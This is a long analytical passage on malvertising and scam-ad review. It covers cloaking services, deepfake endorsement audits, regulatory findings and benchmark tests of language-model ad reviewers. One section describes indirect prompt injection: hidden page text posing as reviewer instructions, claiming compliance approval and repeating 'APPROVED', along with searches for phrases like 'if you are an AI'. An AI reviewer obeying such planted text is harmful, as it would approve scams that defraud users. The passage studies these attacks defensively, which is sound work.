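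Varonis' *1Campaign* (2026) reports on a service built specifically for Google Ads. Its developer has maintained it for more than three years and offers customer support on Telegram. The service gives each visitor a fraud score from 0 to 100 and lets customers choose which countries and devices to admit. It also blocks some visitors regardless of score. It turned away several from Microsoft's network that scored zero, apparently because it recognized them as automated scanners.

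In one campaign, for a site with a bitcoin-themed name, the service had recorded 1,676 visitors and let ten through. The dashboard can't show how many of the 1,666 blocked people and machines were reviewers. Varonis treats block rates above 99% as a sign of how well such tools exclude security companies, but a tool that blocked everybody would have a rate of 100%. If every visitor had come through a paid click at $1, the scammer would have spent about $168 for each person who saw the scam. The real cost was probably lower, because scanners can visit a page without clicking on an ad, but the campaign may still have been turning away many potential victims.

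Varonis, which sells a competing way to inspect such pages, also says that the tool passes Google's screening. Its evidence consists of dashboard screenshots and the developer's own advertising, including a claim that customers can run ads "as anyone using any text or words". The screenshots show that the service was in use, but not how many of its customers' ads Google rejected, and the developer has an obvious reason to exaggerate in its advertising.

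According to CMOtech UK's *Cloaking drives surge in PropellerAds ad safety blocks* (2026), the ad network PropellerAds attributed 1,311 advertiser suspensions in 2025 to cloaking, or 78.2% of the total. Cloaking wasn't among the main reasons it gave for blocking campaigns before launch, where sexual content accounted for 60% of actions and malware alerts for 26%. PropellerAds reserves suspension for confirmed, high-risk or repeated violations, so the 78.2% reflects its penalty rules as well as what scammers do, and shouldn't be read as the share of bad ads that are cloaked.

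### How malvertising reaches a viewer

On Facebook or Google Search, one company takes the advertiser's money, reviews the ad and displays it. Ads on other websites often pass through several companies. A news site, for instance, may let an ad exchange, a company that matches advertisers with websites, fill space on its page. That exchange may offer the space to another exchange, which may do the same. The news site may end up showing an ad from an advertiser it has never heard of, supplied by a company it has no contract with. If each company relies on the next to have checked the ad, a harmful ad can reach the site through the least careful of them.

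Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014), in *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, measured malvertising by visiting tens of thousands of websites daily for three months. They collected 673,596 different ads and checked them with an emulated browser, antivirus programs and 49 blacklists of dangerous sites. About 1% were malicious. Some led to pages that infected a vulnerable browser without any action by the user, while others offered malware disguised as a software update or took over the whole page and sent the visitor elsewhere. The sample included websites with a history of malicious behaviour, which probably raised the figure. But the study may also have missed some malicious ads, because almost three-quarters of the 6,601 incidents were detected through blacklists, which contain only sites that somebody had already identified.

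The share of ads that were malicious varied greatly between ad networks and exceeded a third at some. Most of these networks were small, but one supplied nearly 3% of all the ads in the study and a significant part of the malicious ones. Choosing well-known websites gave users little protection. The 10,000 most popular sites displayed 82.3% of the malicious ads but also 76.6% of all ads, so an ad on those sites was about as risky as the average ad in the study.

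A campaign that Microsoft described in March 2025 led viewers to malware through a chain of four or five layers. It began on illegal streaming sites, whose operators had placed advertising code inside the video frame to earn money from views and clicks. The code sent viewers through one or two other redirecting sites to a page such as a fake technical-support site. From there they reached GitHub, a widely trusted site for sharing software, where the attackers had stored the malware. Once installed, the malware collected details about the computer and then fetched other programs, including some that stole browser passwords and one that allowed remote control.

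Microsoft says the campaign affected nearly one million devices worldwide, in both companies and homes. The attackers signed their early files with 12 digital certificates, which help software look legitimate, and all 12 have since been revoked. GitHub took down the malicious pages, but removing files at the end of a chain leaves the advertising intact, and the attackers can redirect it to a new destination. The case is weak evidence about ad review at Google or Meta, because the ads came from companies willing to do business with pirate sites.

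Dekker argues in the master's thesis *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads* that earlier malvertising studies focused largely on low-tier ad networks and high-risk websites. Dekker instead collected 52,000 Google search ads over 24 days by searching for 605 brands, and recorded the advertiser, redirects and landing page for each ad.

Researchers at New York University and Radboud University also found malware links in mainstream ads, using Google's public ad archive. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported* (2026) describes how they traced 42 ads to a domain that security services had tied to a known malware campaign. They reported one ad and Google removed it, but the other 41 kept running. Blocking the domain, as Bing did when it blacklisted fraudulent domains, would have stopped all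 42, but one of the researchers noted that the operators often rotate their addresses. Even a temporary block would still force them to keep paying for new ones.

### Instructions hidden for an AI reviewer

Cloaking hides the scam from the reviewer. When the reviewer is a language model, a scammer can instead try leaving the scam visible and telling the model to approve it. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read while doing another job. A language model may confuse the scammer's instructions with its real ones because it receives both as text, whereas an older classifier that adds up scores for words can't follow instructions.

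*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes what the team believes is the first reported case of hidden instructions aimed at ad review. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer hid text in the page's code, written to look like new instructions for the reviewing system. In it, the scammer claimed that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "APPROVED" several times.

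Nobody has shown that the hidden instructions worked. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in a heading, which may be why secondary reports disagree about whether it succeeded, but says in the article that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system. The team found the instructions on the page and inferred their purpose from the wording. It has no record of an AI reviewer reading them, or of a platform approving the ad because of them. It rated attacks by the attacker's goal, partly because it could see so little of what succeeded.

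The attempt also carries a risk for the scammer that cloaking doesn't, because anyone who inspects the page's code can find the instructions, and an honest shop has no reason to tell a reviewer that its ad is approved. A platform could use a simple program to search for such text before a language model reads the page. The scammer might respond by disguising the wording. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for building and hiding instructions across all the cases it studied.

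Google looked for hidden instructions on a much larger scale in 2026, using Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It first searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, many in articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each one and then had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. It also found a smaller group of instructions meant to steal data or delete files, mostly with crude methods. None of the categories it reported involved ad review.

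Google reports that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, and two snapshots three months apart are weak evidence of a trend. The security company Forcepoint ran its own search at about the same time. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected that the people behind them were using shared tools.

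Google's search was poorly suited to finding attacks on ad reviewers. It left out most social media, and it used Common Crawl, which saves a page's code without running it, whereas most ads load only when the code runs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that 92.9% of the more than one million ad slots it examined in the archive were empty placeholders. Google could have found instructions on a landing page like the one Unit 42 described only if Common Crawl had visited that page and the server had sent the crawler the text meant for AI reviewers. The absence of ad-review cases from Google's results is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

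### The cloaking that crawlers miss

A crawler can count a cloaked page only if the server shows it the version meant for victims at least once. Invernizzi and colleagues built their profiles around the cloaking packages they had bought, and might not have noticed software that used other signals. Their test sample had a similar bias, because earlier researchers had already identified the counterfeit shops in it. The 18% miss rate therefore describes cloaking that someone had already detected. The researchers also assumed that, before they collected their ads, Google had removed the clumsiest cloakers and left the more mature techniques.

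Studies of phishing, the use of fake pages to steal login details, suggest how large the gap could be. *PhishParrot* cites an analysis of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made software behind such pages, which found cloaking in 96.5% of them. It also cites a crawl of 112,005 phishing sites in 2018 and 2019, which found cloaking on 23% of sites at the start and 34% by the end. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the crawl looked only for cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser, and scammers may never switch on the cloaking in their kits. But researchers who read a kit's code would be expected to find more cloaking, since they don't have to get past it first.

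Comparing detectors also helps show how much each one misses. *ReDence* (2026) describes a system that found 4,042 scam websites, which its developers confirmed and reported to four services that warn people about dangerous pages. Before the reports, Google Safe Browsing covered 16.3% of the sites, and the other three services covered between 15.2% and 20.1%. These percentages would estimate each service's recall if the detectors worked independently. They probably don't, because a site that hides well from one crawler is likely to hide from others, which would make true recall lower. Some of the sites may simply have been too new for the services to have caught. Seven days later, coverage had risen to between 31.3% and 46.1%, although the services credited the researchers' reports for only 412 sites.

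The bias can also conceal changes over time. Suppose 200 of 10,000 ads are cloaked and a crawler detects half of them, so the measured rate is 1%. The next year, 400 of 10,000 are cloaked, but scammers have improved their software and the crawler detects only a quarter. The measured rate is still 1%, although cloaking has doubled. If the crawler had detected any fewer, the measured rate would have fallen.

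Making the comparison in users' own browsers, as Duan and colleagues proposed, would reduce this problem. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested that Google could attach to each ad's link a short summary of what its crawler saw, so the browser could warn the user if the page looked very different. They acknowledged that frequently updated sites would cause false alarms, and that reporting the results to Google would raise privacy concerns. A scammer could also show victims nearly the same page as the crawler, perhaps adding only a small button, but the researchers expected that fewer victims would then click through to the scam.

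## Audits of deepfake endorsements and repeat offenders

Cloakers can hide a landing page from a crawler, but possible victims have to see the ad itself. Anyone can look it up later if the platform keeps a public, searchable archive of the ads it has run, such as Meta's Ad Library. Journalists and researchers use these archives to find forbidden ads that got past review. Archives work well for finding deepfake endorsements because the deception is in the ad.

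### Searching the archive

An auditor usually starts with a search term, such as the name of a politician or an app, and sorts the scams from the legitimate results. One confirmed scam can then lead to others that use the same wording, footage or face, come from the same Facebook page, or link to the same domain.

The British research firm Fenimore Harper searched for ads that mentioned Keir Starmer in the month after the July 2024 election that made him prime minister. Its report, *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation*, counted 259 scam ads among the 595. In one, a deepfake of Starmer promised viewers £1,000 a day and told them "this is not a scam". The landing pages collected names and phone numbers, and callers then pressed people to deposit money on a fake trading platform.

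A few days after the study period, the firm found at least 15 more ads with identical wording, images and links still running. It found them by using Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to give a fraud score to each archived ad that mentioned Starmer. The firm doesn't report how often the scores were wrong.

The 43% is a share of political and issue ads that mentioned one man during one month, so it is weak evidence of how common scams are among Meta's ads as a whole. The archive also gives ranges for spending and views for this class of ad. Fenimore Harper added up the top of each range and got at most £21,025 spent and 891,834 people reached. The reach figure is probably too high even as a maximum, because it comes from impressions, which count a person again each time they see an ad. The spending was low enough that one victim's losses could have paid for all 259 ads.

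At most £99 of that money was in pounds. The rest was in 13 other currencies, including Thai baht and Mexican pesos, even though the ads were about a British prime minister. The scammers may have been using accounts opened or stolen abroad. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) found that another deepfake investment campaign had apparently hijacked verified Facebook pages, including those of political figures or organisations in Bolivia, India, Mexico and Brazil. Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* describes ads from an account that had last posted in 2021. A platform can check an account's currency and history without judging a video, although neither proves fraud.

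Searches can also miss scam ads, because a scammer can leave the famous person's name out of the text and show them only in the video. TBIJ found identical videos that Meta's archive had labelled differently, so a count based on one label would be too low.

It's also risky to read a trend into these counts. Fenimore Harper had earlier found 143 ads with deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, Starmer's predecessor, in a single month, and concluded from the later count that the problem was getting worse. It may have been, but Starmer had also just won an election, which made his face more useful to scammers. Ad counts have a similar problem to raw counts of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) warns that those counts mix together how often people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often that use does harm.

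### The Martin Wolf ads

In March 2025 a former colleague told Martin Wolf, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, that a deepfake of him was appearing in an Instagram ad for a WhatsApp investment group. The newspaper complained and Meta took the ads down. Other people then reported more ads, and each time Meta said it had removed them. Wolf thought the number of ads was low and falling.

In *Playing 'whack-a-mole' with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (2025), a column republished by The Irish Times, Wolf recounted that a colleague then checked the Ad Library and found more than 1,700 ads, made from at least three deepfake videos and a number of doctored images. The ads had reached over 970,000 users in the European Union. That figure excludes Britain, where many of the newspaper's readers live, because the archive gave reach only for the EU, where the law requires it.

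The complaints had therefore revealed only a small part of the campaign. Ten fake accounts bought the ads, an average of about 170 each, and new accounts appeared after Meta banned some of the old ones. Fraudsters on Bing kept their ad counts low, but whoever ran the Wolf ads seems to have been less worried about getting caught. The ads differed slightly from one another, perhaps to get different verdicts from the classifier, although the variation would also have helped the scammers test which version drew the most victims.

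Meta eventually enrolled Wolf in a system that looks for his face in suspected scam ads. "This worked: the deepfakes disappeared," Wolf (2025) wrote in *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud*, concluding that Meta can stop such ads if it is determined to. The result is encouraging but is only one case. Wolf had also complained in a major newspaper, which may have brought extra attention from Meta, and the scammers may have switched to someone else's face.

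### Advertisers that Meta already knew about

Archives can also show whether a platform keeps accepting ads from people it has already caught. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, has tested this with ads for nudifiers, apps and websites that use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. These ads are easier to judge than deepfake endorsements because advertising the product at all breaks Meta's rules.

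Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, published in September 2026, counted 11,336 ads since February. Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of them and taken no action on the other 1,616. At least 5,909 of the ads, or 52%, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. A platform can recognize these without a sophisticated classifier by automatically checking new ads against a list of known domains and publishers.

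The 52% may overstate the share of repeat offenders among all nudifier ads, since an auditor who already knows a domain can find its ads more easily. But the 5,909 ads still ran, and blocking the domains would at least have made the advertisers pay for new ones.

The removal rate is harder to interpret without knowing how long the ads ran. Together they reached millions of users. Katie Paul, director of the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that ads Meta takes down later have already reached people and earned the company money. Meta said criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation. That plausibly explains the ads for new domains, but not why Meta accepted ads for domains it had already been told about.

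In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the nudifier app CrushAI, which had run more than 87,000 ads across at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta said it had been acting against the company since 2023, and it announced new technology for detecting nudifier ads. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reported that Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found another 4,215 ads for 15 services over roughly the next three months. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* put the total for 2025 at more than 25,000. These audits covered different periods and services, so they show that the ads continued but not whether they became more or less common.

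The archive should also help identify who is behind an ad, because EU rules require platforms to disclose who benefits from it. Indicator found that Meta's system appeared to let advertisers enter fake or nonsense names. Disclosures for ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so better ones are evidently possible. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project used disclosures in the Ad Library to connect nudifier ads to GatherOne, a Chinese advertising agency. With that link, Meta can question one business partner instead of pursuing thousands of ads separately.

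### The violation is the missing consent

A deepfake endorsement breaks the rules because the person in it never agreed to appear, but a video doesn't show whether someone consented. Celebrities often endorse products, and an advertiser might have permission to use AI to translate a genuine endorsement into another language. A scammer might put a clip from a real interview next to a false caption, without using AI.

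| | The person agreed | The person didn't agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered footage | Ordinary celebrity endorsement | Real interview clip reused to sell a scam |
| AI-made or altered footage | Authorized AI translation of an endorsement | Deepfake endorsement |

A perfect detector of AI-made media would separate the rows of this table, but a reviewer needs to separate the columns.

In September 2024 a Facebook user posted an altered video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appeared to recommend Plinko, a gambling game, as a way to earn more than a teacher or bus driver. The link to download the game led to a different one. People viewed the post more than 600,000 times and reported it more than 50 times. One user who reported it appealed to the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's content decisions.

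The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* describes a case in which a user paid to promote a post as an ad. Meta disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules but left the original post up, because disabling an ad didn't trigger a check of the post it came from. Only Meta's specialized teams, not its ordinary reviewers, could remove a post for impersonating a famous person to defraud people. Meta said it restricted these removals to make sure that the person hadn't really endorsed the product, and because reviewers in different regions might disagree about what counted as a "fake persona".

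The Board overturned Meta's decision in May 2025, pointing out that the fake was obvious because the voice didn't match Ronaldo's lips. It also thought Meta was probably leaving up a significant amount of scam content to avoid removing a small number of genuine endorsements. In terms of the earlier threshold formula, Meta was acting as if a false positive were very harmful. The Board doubted that it was, because celebrities often have contacts at Meta or extra layers of review that can correct a mistake.

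This is a good argument for letting ordinary reviewers act on obvious cases, but the clues the Board suggested may not last. They were AI watermarks, identifying data in the file, and speech that doesn't match the lips. The Ronaldo video had no standard AI markers, and better software will match the lips to the speech. Legitimate dubbed ads may also have mismatched lips. The misleading link was arguably stronger evidence, since it would have been just as misleading with a flawless video.

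Meta said in its reply, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), that it was "assessing the feasibility" of wider enforcement and building face-matching tools for its reviewers.

The Board also searched the Ad Library for "Plinko app" and found over 3,900 active ads, about 3,500 of them with videos. Several used similar fake endorsements, including deepfakes of the Portuguese footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. The Board didn't count how many, so the number of scams among these ads is unknown.

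### Detecting fakes and matching faces

Synthetic-media detectors are designed to distinguish real media from AI-made or altered media. Researchers often score them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing scores 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, compared published results for eight detectors trained on Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity deepfakes. The detectors scored between 67.5 and 83.0 on Celeb-DF++, a newer collection with fakes made by 22 methods. The researchers then trained a very simple classifier on top of a general-purpose image model that was not designed to detect fakes. It scored 79.7, beating seven of the eight detectors. This suggests that a good score on the benchmark may depend more on general image understanding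 than on the ability to detect forgery.

If the scores for real and fake videos follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 83 could catch 75% of fakes while wrongly flagging 25% of real videos. If 1% of celebrity ads are fake, only about 3% of the ads it flags will be fake. If 43% are fake, which is the share of scams among the Starmer ads, about 69% will be. Such a detector is therefore much more useful when the platform runs it only on ads that are already suspicious.

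Results also depend heavily on the method used to make the fake. The simple classifier's score ranged from 60.5 for the hardest method in Celeb-DF++ to 94.8 for the easiest. A similar classifier for synthetic speech caught 88.8% of fakes on average across 84 speech generators, but only 39.2% from the hardest one. Such an average can overstate how well a detector would work against scammers, who have every reason to keep using whichever tool gets through. Detectors tend to do even worse outside the benchmarks. Pagon and colleagues cite *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which found large drops in AUC for open-source detectors on deepfakes in circulation, and the *SAFE Challenge*, where audio detectors did much worse on recordings that had been processed to disguise them.

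Face matching identifies who is in an ad, rather than how the ad was made. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that software turns each face into numbers that represent its features and compares them with the numbers for a known person. According to *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024), Meta does this only when its systems already suspect that an ad is a scam using a public figure. Meta compares the face in the ad with the person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures, and blocks the ad if the faces match and Meta concludes that the ad is a scam.

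Face matching works equally well on deepfakes and stolen interview clips, but it doesn't show whether the person agreed to appear. This hardly matters for Wolf, who says he never offers investment advice, so an investment ad with his face in it is a scam. When a footballer has real sponsors, the platform still needs a way to check with the footballer or an agent.

Meta reports that expanding face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it detected and removed in testing, though it doesn't give the underlying counts. If the supply of these ads stayed the same and the extra removals were correct, the earlier system had been catching less than half of the scam ads, since detection can't exceed 100%. Face matching checks ads that are already under suspicion. Many of these ads had probably looked suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, and a match with a celebrity's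 face gave the system enough evidence to block them.

By September 2025 the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures. Those in the EU and the UK have to opt in, while Meta's original plan elsewhere was to enrol people and let them opt out. The system can't protect anyone who isn't enrolled, and it doesn't help against ads that feature an invented doctor or financial adviser. It also doesn't check ads that the first classifier classifies as safe.

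Meta's other evidence comes from user reports. Reports of celebrity scam ads, relative to total ad views, fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025, when Meta was also using other measures. For scam ads of all kinds, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Horwitz and Tham (2025) that user reports had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Meta (2026) says that newer AI systems helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, though that figure is for fake accounts, not ads. All of these falls could reflect fewer scams, but they could also reflect more convincing fakes, because people don't report ads they believe.

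### The European Commission's preliminary findings

In press release IP/26/2670, dated December 3, 2026, the European Commission set out preliminary findings against Meta under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission singled out ads that used AI-made or altered media to falsely suggest that public figures had profited from an investment. It considered that Meta hadn't properly examined this tactic, although scammers used it repeatedly. Meta had listed scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and the risk had stayed largely the same.

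The Commission also said that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically, and hadn't given users adequate tools for reporting them. This fits what the *Financial Times* found in the Ad Library. The Commission wants Meta to identify who is behind its ads, for example through advertiser verification, to train human reviewers better, and to exchange warnings with banks. On verification, Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) set a goal of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March.

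These findings are preliminary, and Meta can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing before any decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), so the maximum fine based on that figure would be over $12 billion.

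The investigation drew on public evidence, Meta's answers to requests for information, and complaints from Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, so the Commission has seen more than an outside auditor can. But the Commission doesn't explain in its press release how it arrived at "millions" of scam ads and "billions" of impressions, which makes those totals hard to check.

"We flat out reject this," Stone wrote on X, as quoted in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026). Stone argued that the Commission was ignoring work that users don't see, and said Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before any user had complained.

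Both sides' figures could be right, because Meta could have removed 159 million scam ads and still shown millions of others in the EU. The 92% is the share of removed ads that Meta took down before anyone complained, so it doesn't show what share of all scam ads Meta caught. People may also have seen those ads before Meta removed them.

Prevalence would be a more useful number. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives it for some other kinds of content, such as violent images, which made up 0.15% to 0.16% of content views on Facebook. For scam ads, the report instead repeats the 159 million and 92% figures, and Meta promises more comprehensive data in future.

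### The ads nobody can count

Outside auditors can't supply the missing prevalence figure because they find only the ads that match their searches, so their counts are minimums. The Tech Transparency Project found thousands of nudifier ads placed through a large Chinese partner of Meta, while Indicator could link only about 40 ads in its own sample to that company, based on similar names. The two groups used different samples and methods, but each probably missed many ads that the other found. Auditors also depend on the platform for their data, and Meta has removed scam ads from Ad Library search results. In October 2025, the European Commission also preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

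Even a complete archive would leave out the ads that review stopped before they ran, so it couldn't show what share review caught. Indicator found 11,336 nudifier ads that ran. Meta's initial review would have caught about 90% of the total if it had rejected another 100,000 beforehand, but only about 8% if it had rejected another 1,000.

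## Controlled tests of models that review ads

Unlike archive auditors, researchers who run a controlled test already know the correct verdict on every ad they give a review model, so they can count false positives and false negatives directly. The results depend heavily on which ads they choose and who decides the correct verdicts. Google and Meta tested their own systems on private data, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

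### Reviewing one ad in a thousand

Running a large language model on every ad would take too much computing power, so Google had to choose which ads to send to one. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that started with 400 million image ads collected over 30 days. It selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations, or scored highly on older classifiers. It then removed duplicates and inactive ads, grouped similar images, and picked representatives, which left about 400,000 images for the language model to review. The system copied each verdict to near-duplicate images and used the new labels to choose candidates for the next round.

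Copying the verdicts doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. Overall, the system labelled about twice as many images as an older classifier, with higher precision, so it found roughly twice as many real violations or more. It helped remove more than 15% of the views of violating image ads under the one policy tested, which restricts sexual content. But nudity, like tobacco, is visible in an image, so the result may not carry over to scams.

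The design gives ads that look alike the same verdict, which makes it harder to get an ad through by submitting 100 slightly different copies. But a wrong verdict can also spread to many legitimate ads. Because the search starts from known violations, known offenders and older classifiers, a new kind of violation from a new account may never reach the language model.

"Twice the recall" also leaves the actual recall unknown. The later tobacco test by Luo and colleagues allows a rough estimate. The relative recall of the new and older models, 63.4% and 48.2%, adds up to 111.6%, so both models caught the same 11.6% of the pooled violations. The new model therefore caught about 24% of the violations the older one caught. If the two models' misses are unrelated, 24% is also the new model's recall on all tobacco images. Its recall would be lower if both models tend to miss the same images, and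 higher if they tend to catch different kinds of images.

Google has also tried judging advertisers along with their ads. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) note that bad advertisers exploit inconsistent decisions by creating many similar ads, hoping some will get through. Inconsistency also hurts honest advertisers, who may see one ad approved and a similar one rejected. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra a profile of each advertiser, built from its ads, web domains, targeting choices and other information. They asked the model to describe the business and decide whether it was breaking the sexual-content policy.

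The model was 95% accurate, but its aim was to recognize good advertisers whose ads Google's classifiers flagged too often. For good advertisers, its precision was 97% and its recall 95%. These figures imply that it also cleared very roughly 5% of the violators. The test was small. The researchers labelled several hundred advertisers by hand, used about two-thirds to improve the instructions, and kept the rest for the final test. If that left 100 advertisers, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. A hijacked account belonging to a reputable business would also have a good profile, so the model might clear it too.

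### Comparing an ad with its landing page

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) tested a Meta system that decides whether a landing page delivers what the ad promises. A content model examines the ad's text, images and video, along with text and screenshots from the landing page. It writes one factual summary of the ad and one of the page, each 200 to 400 words long, without giving a verdict. A policy model then decides whether the ad is misleading, using only the two summaries and a description of the policy.

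When a policy changes, the platform can retrain the policy model on text alone, without retraining a system that processes video. Reviewers can also read the summaries to see what a verdict was based on. But the policy model can't use anything the content model leaves out. For example, a general summary of a diet-pill ad might omit the one promise that breaks the policy.

The researchers dealt with this by training the models in turn. They first trained the policy model on summaries of ads with known verdicts. Then they had the content model write 16 summaries for each ad and rewarded it for those that led the policy model to the right verdict. They repeated this for three rounds. A third model invented landing-page summaries for extra training, some that contradicted the ad and some that only looked suspicious.

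Rewarding summaries for producing the right verdict could teach the content model to invent helpful details. Ahmed and colleagues limited how far the model could drift from its original behaviour and found this sufficient, so they didn't add a separate reward for accuracy. A platform would still need to check the summaries against the ads before showing them to advertisers as reasons for a rejection.

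The training set had about 120,000 ads, 55% of them legitimate and 45% misleading. A larger AI model supplied most of the labels, some of which were presumably wrong. The test set had about 2,000 other ads with labels corrected by experts. The researchers weighted these ads to reflect the estimated frequency of each kind in practice.

The researchers scored each system by F1, separately for legitimate and misleading ads. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. The table also shows the two error rates, which follow from the published recall figures.

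| System | Legitimate ads wrongly flagged | Misleading ads missed | F1, legitimate ads | F1, misleading ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, no training | 47.6% | 3.3% | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| One model, standard training | 26.1% | 6.6% | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Two models, no training | 48.3% | 2.2% | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Two models, full training | 19.5% | 6.7% | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Two models, trained without real violations | 22.0% | 6.4% | 78.2 | 93.6 |

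The main result is a 23.6% relative gain in F1 on legitimate ads, from 64.14 for the single untrained model to 79.25 for the fully trained pair. Most of that gain came from training, since splitting the work between two untrained models added less than a point. The trained pair scored only three points higher than the best of the other trained systems on this measure, which learned from its own successful reasoning and scored 76.24. The pair's score fell from 74.75 to 72.25 in the second round of training before reaching 79.25 in the third, so part of its lead may depend on when training stopped.

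The fully trained system wrongly flagged far fewer legitimate ads than the untrained model, but it missed twice as many misleading ones. Ahmed and colleagues chose F1 on legitimate ads as their main measure because a false positive blocks an honest advertiser. A company more worried about victims' losses might prefer the untrained model, or lower the trained system's enforcement threshold.

The two F1 scores are calculated from the same mistakes but different correct decisions, so the score for the rarer kind of ad rises more when the model makes fewer mistakes. In this test, legitimate ads were rarer. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 77% of the weighted test set was misleading. That share is far too high for ordinary advertising, so these ads probably came from a group already under suspicion.

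If 1% of 100,000 ordinary ads were misleading and the error rates stayed the same, the system would correctly flag about 930 misleading ads and wrongly flag about 19,300 others. Ordinary ads are probably easier to judge, so the real result should be better. Still, the test supports using the system on ads that another method has already selected, rather than on all ads.

One version of the system was trained without real violations, using real legitimate ads and misleading ads written by a model. Its F1 on misleading ads was within 0.2 points of the full version's. Training this way could help a platform enforce a new policy before it has collected many examples of violations. But the invented ads can include only tricks that the model can generate, and the test doesn't show how well the system handles a trick that nobody has seen before.

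The task is also narrower than detecting scams. Under the instructions that Ahmed and colleagues published, an ad is misleading only if the landing page isn't about the same topic, offer or intent. The deepfake ad for a trading app described earlier could pass because it leads to a sign-up page for the same app, even though both would be part of the same fraud.

This comparison of an ad with its landing page, like any other, fails if cloaking hides the true page from the crawler. Meta's test used several copies of each landing page and flagged an ad if any copy seemed misleading. This helps if a scammer changes the page between visits, but not if the site recognizes the crawler every time. Checking several copies also gives honest ads more chances to be wrongly flagged. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per copy, four independent copies would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of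 the time.

Cloaking could also distort the test. If the experts judged the same copies of the page as the models, they would have labelled a well-cloaked scam as legitimate, and the system's approval of it would have counted as correct.

### What goes into the test

Meta's test used ads from its normal business, while other researchers have deliberately collected difficult cases. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains content from Chinese online shops where sellers had disguised forbidden claims about products such as weight-loss aids, health supplements and treatments that supposedly make people taller. Sellers misspelled words, used euphemisms or cropped images so that customers would understand a claim but software might not detect it. After filtering, the benchmark contained 2,833 texts and 13,961 images, which experts labelled using rules based on Chinese advertising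 law.

The researchers tested 26 models and compared them with three human experts. Because an item can break several rules, they measured both partial accuracy, which requires at least one correct label, and full accuracy, which requires exactly the right set of labels.

| | Best model, partial | Experts, partial | Best model, full | Experts, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | 54.6% | 69.3% | 31.6% | 57.0% |
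| Images | 58.8% | 69.2% | 27.0% | 51.4% |

The experts did better, but they also disagreed with the reference labels quite often. Their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 for texts and 0.75 for images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Xu and colleagues regard this as substantial agreement, but a model's score still includes some cases where reasonable people could disagree about the correct answer.

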